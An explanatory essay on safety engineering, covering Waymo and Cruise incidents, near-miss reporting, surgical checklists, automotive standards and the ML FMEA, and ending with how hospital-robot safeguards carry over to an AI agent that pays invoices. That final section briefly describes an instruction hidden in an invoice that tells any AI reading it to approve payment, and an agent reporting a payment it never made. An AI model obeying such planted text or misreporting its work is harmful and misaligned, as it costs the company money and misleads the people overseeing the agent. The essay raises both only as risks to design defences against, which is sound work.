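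Someone could reasonably argue that the restriction will do harm. A passenger who can't take a robotaxi to the airport by freeway may ride with a human driver instead, and on city streets human drivers crash more often than robotaxis. None of the 24 incidents in the two freeway recalls caused a collision or an injury.

But the crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it can't show that Waymo is safer there. Twenty-four incidents are also too few to be reassuring, because by the rule of three they are compatible with a collision in as many as one in eight. Even that estimate is optimistic, since cars that enter the same closure on the same night don't provide independent evidence. A collision at freeway speed could kill a road worker, who gains nothing from the passenger's quicker trip.

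The crash record does justify letting Waymo keep driving in cities, where it makes more than half a million trips a week, and the DMV did not restrict its driving there. Philip Koopman, whose objections to average safety figures apply here too, welcomed the restriction as firmer than earlier responses.

### The school bus recall

Waymo repaired a different fault a year before the freeway restriction, and that repair has been tested for longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 update that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

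Waymo decided on a recall in December 2025, after it had already installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo thought its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had by then counted 19 illegal passings of school buses, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

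On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

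This time the car had stopped as it should, but a person's mistake sent it on. This car would have passed a test that checked only whether Waymo had corrected the August software. The test should instead check whether cars stay behind stopped buses, whatever the cause of a failure. The incident also shows a weakness in the June freeway remedy, which relied partly on more help from remote staff.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the school bus remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

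Eight months without a citation is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Schools were on holiday for part of that time, and a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation. Waymo's recall report says the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to one. The number of passings per thousand stopped buses, before and after each change, would be much stronger evidence.

### Cruise and the value of honest reports

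California treated Cruise more severely than Waymo. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. California then suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits.

The injury was one reason. Another was that, according to the DMV, the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company later commissioned an inquiry, which found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not told officials about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

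In both the wider suspension and the narrower one for Waymo, the DMV withdrew the part of the permission that the evidence affected. A fault in recognising roadworks casts doubt on driving near roadworks, whereas a company that leaves out the worst part of an accident casts doubt on everything it has reported, including the miles it drove without trouble.

The rule of three shows how much underreporting weakens a safety record. If a maker reports only a share *q* of the serious injuries its robots cause, then *n* hours without a reported injury support a rate below 3/(*qn*), rather than the 3/*n* that full reporting would support. For a maker that reports one injury in four, a year of 73,000 robot-hours with no reported injury is only as strong as 18,250 hours with full reporting. The evidence would be even weaker in practice, because a company that hides some incidents is likely to hide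 the most serious ones.

This is why an honest report of a fault can justify more trust in a company, even as it lowers trust in the product. Waymo's school bus report includes a case that its own monitoring found and no police officer had noticed. Its November filing lists the three incidents that followed its failed attempt to restrict freeway driving. Outsiders still had to apply pressure, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that media reports prompted the first federal inquiry into the school bus incidents.

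Regulators and customers can easily discourage this honesty. If the hospital ended its contract with any maker that reported more than ten incidents, makers would soon underreport to stay within the limit. The hospital should reserve its heaviest penalty for concealing an incident and impose a much lighter one for the incident itself.

### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. All 24 of Waymo's closed-lane incidents were near misses. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than injuries. If the danger from the robots doubled, the hospital might wait years for an injury to reveal it, but could detect it within a year or two by counting navigation errors.

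People report near misses only if it's easy and safe for them. A porter who expects a reprimand for propping open a door won't report that a robot nearly went through it. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules can generally avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports.

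Each report should record what prevented the harm. If the protective sensor stopped the robot, the report is evidence of both a navigation error and a working sensor. If the patient jumped aside, no safeguard worked, and a slower patient would have been hurt. The phrase "no collisions or injuries" describes both cases. For Waymo's cars in closed lanes, the report should record whether the software avoided the workers or no workers were in the way.

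A rising number of reports may be good news. If the hospital sets up a reporting scheme in January and gets four times as many reports by June, staff have probably started to report what they used to ignore. The hospital can check this against the robots' logs, which don't depend on staff choosing to fill in a form.

### Keeping watch after years without an accident

Near misses can also make people less careful. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had found hot-gas damage on the seals of its booster rockets after several flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The Nimrod's fuel leaks became routine in much the same way.

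Attention also slackens when nothing goes wrong. The hospital's staff make 7,300 morning sensor checks a year, and the sensors develop about 0.73 hidden faults in that time, or about one for every 10,000 checks. A conscientious porter could check all 20 robots every morning for more than a year without finding a fault, and it would be natural to start ticking the boxes without inspecting the robots.

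Telling the porter to concentrate is unlikely to help for long. It would be better to have the robot record whether it drove at the padded post and stopped. A supervisor could also plant a fault once a month by unplugging a sensor, as in the test of the inspector. Staff would then have a fault to find about once every 600 checks, and the hospital would learn how often they miss one.

The hospital can also make the robots' permission expire every year unless someone renews it in writing. This gives people a reason to review the evidence even if there hasn't been an accident. They should look at near misses, software changes and the results of the planted faults, as well as the number of injuries.

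A clean record is weak support for dropping the morning check, because the check is one reason the record is clean. In corridors and ordinary wards, the hospital expects 0.5 serious injuries per million robot-hours with the check and 0.9 without it. The difference over a year is far too small to notice, so a manager could drop the check because it never finds anything, see no rise in injuries and conclude that it had been a waste of time.

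## Carrying a framework from one field to another

The hospital's rules for its robots took a lot of work, so a company that wants an AI agent to pay its invoices might copy them. Some of the rules would work for payments too, but others would fail, perhaps without anyone noticing, because they depend on facts about robots.

A safer method is to list the assumptions the framework relied on in the field where it worked, test each one in the new field, and replace any part that depends on an assumption that fails. Six assumptions are worth testing every time, and all six hold for a passenger lift.

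| Assumption | How a lift meets it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| People know how it fails | Ropes, brakes and doors have failed in much the same ways for generations | The list of required safeguards |
| Its parts fail independently | Each rope has its own anchorage | Any calculation that multiplies small probabilities |
| It stays the same | People ride in the same lift that the examiner tested | Certificates and old test results |
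| It has a safe state | A halted car can hold people until rescuers arrive | The shutdown control |
| One owner is responsible | The owner must take a defective lift out of service | Any report that someone has to act on |
| Harm shows quickly | People notice a fall or a trapped passenger at once | The accident record |

Parts of a framework can still be useful when one of its assumptions fails. For example, an aircraft in flight has no safe state, but its makers can still analyse failures and learn from accidents.

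These six don't cover everything. A framework may also depend on training and habits that nobody wrote down because everyone in the original field had them. Surgical checklists are the best-measured case of a safety practice moving between fields. Hospitals seem to have copied the checklists more faithfully than the habits.

### Checklists in surgery

*The Moment of Patient Safety* describes how health policymakers took aviation as a model for patient safety around 2000 and borrowed confidential reporting, simulation training and pre-flight checklists. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check items such as allergies, antibiotics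 and the sponge count.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The results were so good that health authorities adopted the checklist widely. From July 2010, Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after hospitals introduced checklists.

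| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals but by only about 8% in Ontario, a drop that could be due to chance. The Ontario study was large enough to detect a halving, so the checklist did not halve deaths there. It may have had a smaller effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

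### Why the two studies disagree

The researchers argued about this in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the first study, blamed how Ontario introduced the checklist and how David Urbach's team measured the results. Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the first study's effect was implausibly large.

Two of the objections to the Ontario study are weak. Haynes and Gawande say it measured results too soon, only three months after each hospital began using the checklist, but their own study started collecting results in the first week. They also point out that most of the Ontario operations (61%) were low-risk day surgery, where almost nobody dies with or without a checklist. But the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital also fell by only about 8%, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

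Their better argument is that many Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but such high self-reported compliance is unlikely to be accurate. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers Harvard safety researcher Lucian Leape's editorial about the study. The province did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort.

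Records can differ greatly from practice. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared medical records with video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. According to the records, teams completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed them completing only 47%. The researchers counted an item on the video only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. But the staff had agreed to be filmed, and they probably took more care than usual because they knew they were on camera.

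There are also good reasons to doubt the size of the first result. The study had no comparison group, and staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied. One hospital was already carrying out all six of the tracked safety measures for 94% of its patients. That figure did not change, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication within the team might explain the drop, but so might luck or the extra attention.

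The mechanism is much clearer in another hospital, where the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96% and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. A checklist can help a great deal where staff often miss an important step, but much less where they seldom do. Consistent with this, a review of 25 studies found fewer complications with the checklist in poorer settings but no clear effect in developed countries, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

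Later studies have not settled the argument. The one published randomised trial covered only two hospitals and found fewer complications but no clear fall in deaths. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but hospitals that stick with such a programme are probably better run anyway. A Dutch study shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The odds of death fell by 77% where teams completed the whole checklist, and rose by 57% where they skipped it. Skipping a checklist can't make surgery much more dangerous than it was before it existed, so teams were probably skipping it for their sickest patients.

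The most likely explanation is that the checklist helps teams that stop and talk, though it prevents far fewer than half of deaths, and that a ministry's order gets forms completed more reliably than it gets teams to talk. Airline pilots practise their checklists in simulators, and examiners watch them do it. A hospital that borrows the list has to replace that training and scrutiny with its own, and keep it going. In *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital*, use of the checklist peaked at 60% during its introduction and later fell to 29.4%. Hospitals can reverse such a decline. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist*, two hospitals that redesigned and relaunched their checklist got teams to complete more of it.

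### From process plants to cars

The safety standards for industrial electronics also had to change when engineers took them into a new field. IEC 61508, which defines safety integrity levels, owes much to the process industries. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives the standard's two basic principles. Engineers follow a set process over the product's whole life to find and remove design errors, and they use probabilities to deal with the failures that remain. Several industries have written their own versions of the standard, such as the car industry's ISO 26262.

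A chemical plant has trained operators, a fence and often a separate system that can shut the process down. A carmaker sells one design to millions of people with no special training, and it can't cut the engine on a motorway whenever a sensor malfunctions. ISO 26262 therefore kept the two principles but changed how engineers rate a risk. They consider how badly someone could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. The first edition applied only to mass-produced passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms, according to BSI, the British standards body.

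*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that ISO 26262 covers only hazards that come from a malfunction, such as a failed sensor. This assumption carried over from the plants, and it was reasonable for brakes and airbags because engineers can specify fairly completely what a brake should do. It was no longer enough once cars had to recognise what was in front of them, because a camera can work perfectly while the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into closed freeway lanes even though no part was broken.

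ISO 21448, first published in 2019, deals with harm from a function that works as built but isn't good enough. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how the standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether anyone knows about them. Suppose a car's software fails to recognise people pushing bicycles at night. The situation is unsafe and unknown until someone discovers it, perhaps through testing, after which it is unsafe but known. The maker can then improve the software or keep the car off the road at night.

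*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) points out that ISO 21448 doesn't explain how to decide when few enough unknown dangers remain. The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how often they occur. If a car drives a million miles without meeting a new kind of dangerous situation, it probably meets fewer than three per million miles. But that figure doesn't show how bad the next one will be. Burton and McDermid therefore want makers to design cars that can cope with situations nobody foresaw, which the standard does not address.

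ISO 26262 and the first version of ISO 21448 assumed that a person was supervising the car, according to *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). UL 4600, released in 2020, is for vehicles with no driver to take over. It sets out what the maker's safety case must address but lets the maker choose the methods. Driverless cars also need a replacement for controllability, the driver's ability to avoid harm. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes, among other things, measuring how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do.

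The newer standards add to ISO 26262 without replacing it, because a driverless car's brakes can still fail. If the maker of the hospital's robots advertises compliance with IEC 61508 alone, that is useful evidence about the electronics but hardly any about whether the software can tell a patient from a curtain.

### Failure analysis for machine learning

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both require makers to deal with the risks of machine learning, but don't give them a detailed technique for doing so. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, set out to provide one in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They adapted a version of FMEA that factories use to examine each step of a manufacturing process. Ordinary FMEA goes through a product part by part, which doesn't suit a trained model because its parts have no separate jobs that an engineer could list.

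They divide the making of a model into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying how the model performs in use. Each step has its own failure modes and suggested precautions. For the hospital's robots, the first few might be:

- **Requesting data:** nobody asks for pictures of dim corridors, so the model never learns to recognise people in them.
- **Collecting data:** the work takes so long that the hospital has changed its beds and trolleys by the time training starts.
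- **Importing data:** the clocks on the camera and the distance sensor disagree, so a walking patient seems to be in two places at once.

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method and illustrated the changes with autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It added a "Step Zero", in which developers define the problem and analyse the hazards of the whole system before requesting any data. Another new step covers the answers used as correct in training, or the score that training is meant to increase. For example, if the people labelling pictures mark wheelchair users as furniture, more training will only make the model better at repeating the mistake.

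The 2026 paper also defines separate severity, occurrence and detection scales for machine learning, because the usual ones had proved ambiguous. Better scales should help, but the original method multiplies the three scores, so the result has the same arithmetical problems as any other risk priority number.

The first paper acknowledges that machine-learning experts already know most of the precautions. The framework helps by getting them to apply those precautions in order, and before the model performs badly. A completed analysis is evidence that the maker was careful, but a careful process can still produce a model with a dangerous blind spot, so buyers should also ask for test results.

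### Guarding an AI part or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective*, compare AI with the off-the-shelf software that engineers have built into critical systems without knowing how carefully it was written. Some engineers assumed that the software would sometimes fail and surrounded it with simpler, well-checked parts. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat AI in much the same way. The alternative is to seek assurance about the AI itself through careful training, built-in restrictions and extensive testing.

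Their main argument for guards is that testing alone proves little. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even. If engineers have also studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same test makes another 10*n* hours without a failure likely. For the hospital's robots, one year without a failure would then support a forecast of about ten more, instead of an even chance of one more.

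That extra confidence comes from understanding how the system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI at present. They are also unimpressed by safety plans that rely on adjusting the model to correct its own faults, an approach that *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* likens to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

But guards also have a serious difficulty, which is that they must detect what is happening. This is easy for the robots' protective sensor, since a robot can stop for anything in its way, whether it is a patient or a laundry basket. A car on a motorway can't brake hard for every plastic bag, so its guard has to tell a bag from a child, and that takes AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers, in which a guard that uses some AI is backed up by a simpler or different guard, and the last one is conventional. This works only as far as the layers fail independently,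 and fog could blind several of them at once.

They accept that most systems will need some of each approach. The hospital's figures support this, since halving either the navigation errors or the sensor's misses would halve the expected injuries.

Both approaches are hard to apply when the company gives its agent an open-ended task, such as "keep our suppliers happy". A guard needs a definition of a wrong action. A simple program can check that a payment matches an order, but it can't judge whether an email to an angry supplier concedes too much. Testing the AI is no easier, because the tests should resemble the real work, and nobody can say in advance what that work will include.

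The company can narrow the agent's task until it is clear what counts as a mistake, or accept that mistakes will happen and make sure it can recover. Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on recovery for general-purpose AI, except where the harm would be irreversible. The agent could therefore draft emails for a person to send, and pay invoices under fixed rules.

### From the hospital's robots to an invoice agent

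Suppose the agent handles 20 invoices each working day, or about 5,000 a year, and the bank caps its payments at $5,000 a day. The table covers the robots' safeguards one at a time.

| For the robots | For the invoice agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tasks and places | Only approved suppliers, and only invoices that match an order | Yes |
| A list of failure modes, such as a blind sensor | A new list, including double payments, misread amounts and forged invoices | The method does, but the contents must change |
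| At most one serious injury per million robot-hours | At most one wrong payment per 10,000 invoices | Must change, because hours don't measure the agent's work |
| A sensor that cuts power to the wheels | A simple program that blocks any payment that doesn't match the company's records | Yes |
| A separate battery for the sensor | A check that doesn't use the agent's model or its reading of the invoice | The principle does, but the design must change |
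| A padded post each morning | A planted false invoice each morning | Yes |
| Stopping within 1.4 metres | Holding each payment for two hours so that someone can cancel it | Must change |
| A button that any passer-by can press | Nothing, since nobody walks past a payment | No counterpart |
| Inspection for worn brakes | Nothing, since software doesn't wear out | No counterpart |
| Nothing in the robots' rules | Defences against people who forge invoices | No counterpart among the robots |

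To write the new list of failures, the company can borrow from HAZOP, a method for working out what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts for AI, such as "is a lie". A late payment might bring a penalty, and an absent one might stop a delivery. With the new prompt, the company would also consider a worse failure, in which the agent reports a payment it never made.

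The arithmetic carries over well. The company allows one wrong payment every two years. By the rule of three, showing that the agent alone meets this limit would take 30,000 invoices, or six years. With the checking program, the company can split the problem as the hospital did. Suppose the agent gets 1 invoice in 200 wrong, or 25 a year, and the program misses 1 mistake in 100. The company should expect 0.25 wrong payments a year, half its limit. Even if the agent averages 35 mistakes a year, the expected number is 0.35, which is still within the limit.

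Testing the program is also much easier than testing the robots' sensor. The company can run 300 false invoices through the program in an afternoon without endangering anyone, and repeat the test whenever the agent's model changes. The contract should therefore require notice of those changes.

The calculation fails for fraud because a criminal who finds a gap will keep using it, whereas a wet floor occurs regardless of the robots' weak points. Suppose a criminal copies a real supplier's invoice and changes only the bank account number. If the program compares names and amounts but not account numbers, it will miss this forgery every time. One such invoice a month would cause 12 wrong payments a year, 24 times the limit. The program should therefore take account numbers from the company's own records and never from the invoice. If a supplier asks to change its account number, a person should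 ring the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

A second AI model would be a poor substitute for the simple program, because an instruction hidden in an invoice, telling any AI that read it to approve the payment, might fool both models. Two copies of the same model would be even more likely to fail together, like two sensors behind one dirty cover.

The company can't assume that harm will show quickly either. Everyone in a corridor notices a collision, but a supplier who hasn't been paid may wait 30 days before complaining. A faulty agent could stay within its daily cap all that time, so someone has to compare the payments with the orders every day.

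It is harder to tell who is responsible for an agent than for a lift. One firm may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, and the company gives it access to the money. The model's developer can't analyse the hazards of paying this company's invoices, because it doesn't know how each customer will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application has to do this analysis. The company should find out whether the agent's seller has done it. If not, the company has to do it before connecting the agent to a bank account.

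### When borrowed rules are too strict

A framework can also do harm if its standards are too high. Industrial safety engineers often rank precautions in a hierarchy. Removing a danger comes first, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls such as guards. Training and procedures rank near the bottom because they depend on people. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) applied such a hierarchy to 42 precautions that teams in four British hospitals had planned. They classed 35 as weak, including extra hours for a pharmacist on the ward and a trolley stocked with everything needed to treat sepsis.

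Liberati and colleagues argue that the hierarchy suits hospitals badly. It puts all training in one category, whether staff watch a slide show or rehearse an emergency together, and doesn't account for how well a precaution fits the danger. If nurses miss sepsis because they don't know its unusual signs, training them may work better than new equipment. A hospital that rejected every precaution ranked as weak would lose most of its practical options.

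The study did not measure whether the 35 precautions worked, so it can't show that the hierarchy ranked them wrongly. Surgical checklists would also count as weak under the hierarchy, and Ontario's experience with them is roughly what you would expect from that ranking. The hierarchy is a useful prompt to look for a stronger precaution, but a poor reason to reject a cheap one when nothing stronger is available.

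Rules that suit a dangerous task can be too strict for a harmless one. Suppose the company applies rules like those for its invoice agent to a second agent, which suggests times for internal meetings. A person must now approve every suggestion, which takes two minutes. If 1 suggestion in 200 is wrong, staff spend 400 minutes on approvals for each mistake they catch. Without the rule, someone would notice the mistake and spend perhaps five minutes moving the meeting.

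The approvals may do more harm by making staff careless than by wasting their time. Staff who approve 40 harmless suggestions a day will soon stop reading them, and may then approve a change to a supplier's bank account just as quickly. The company should drop the approvals for meetings. The only limit it should keep is that the agent can see when people are busy but not why, because a misplaced meeting is easy to move, while the disclosure of a colleague's appointment at a cancer clinic can't be undone.
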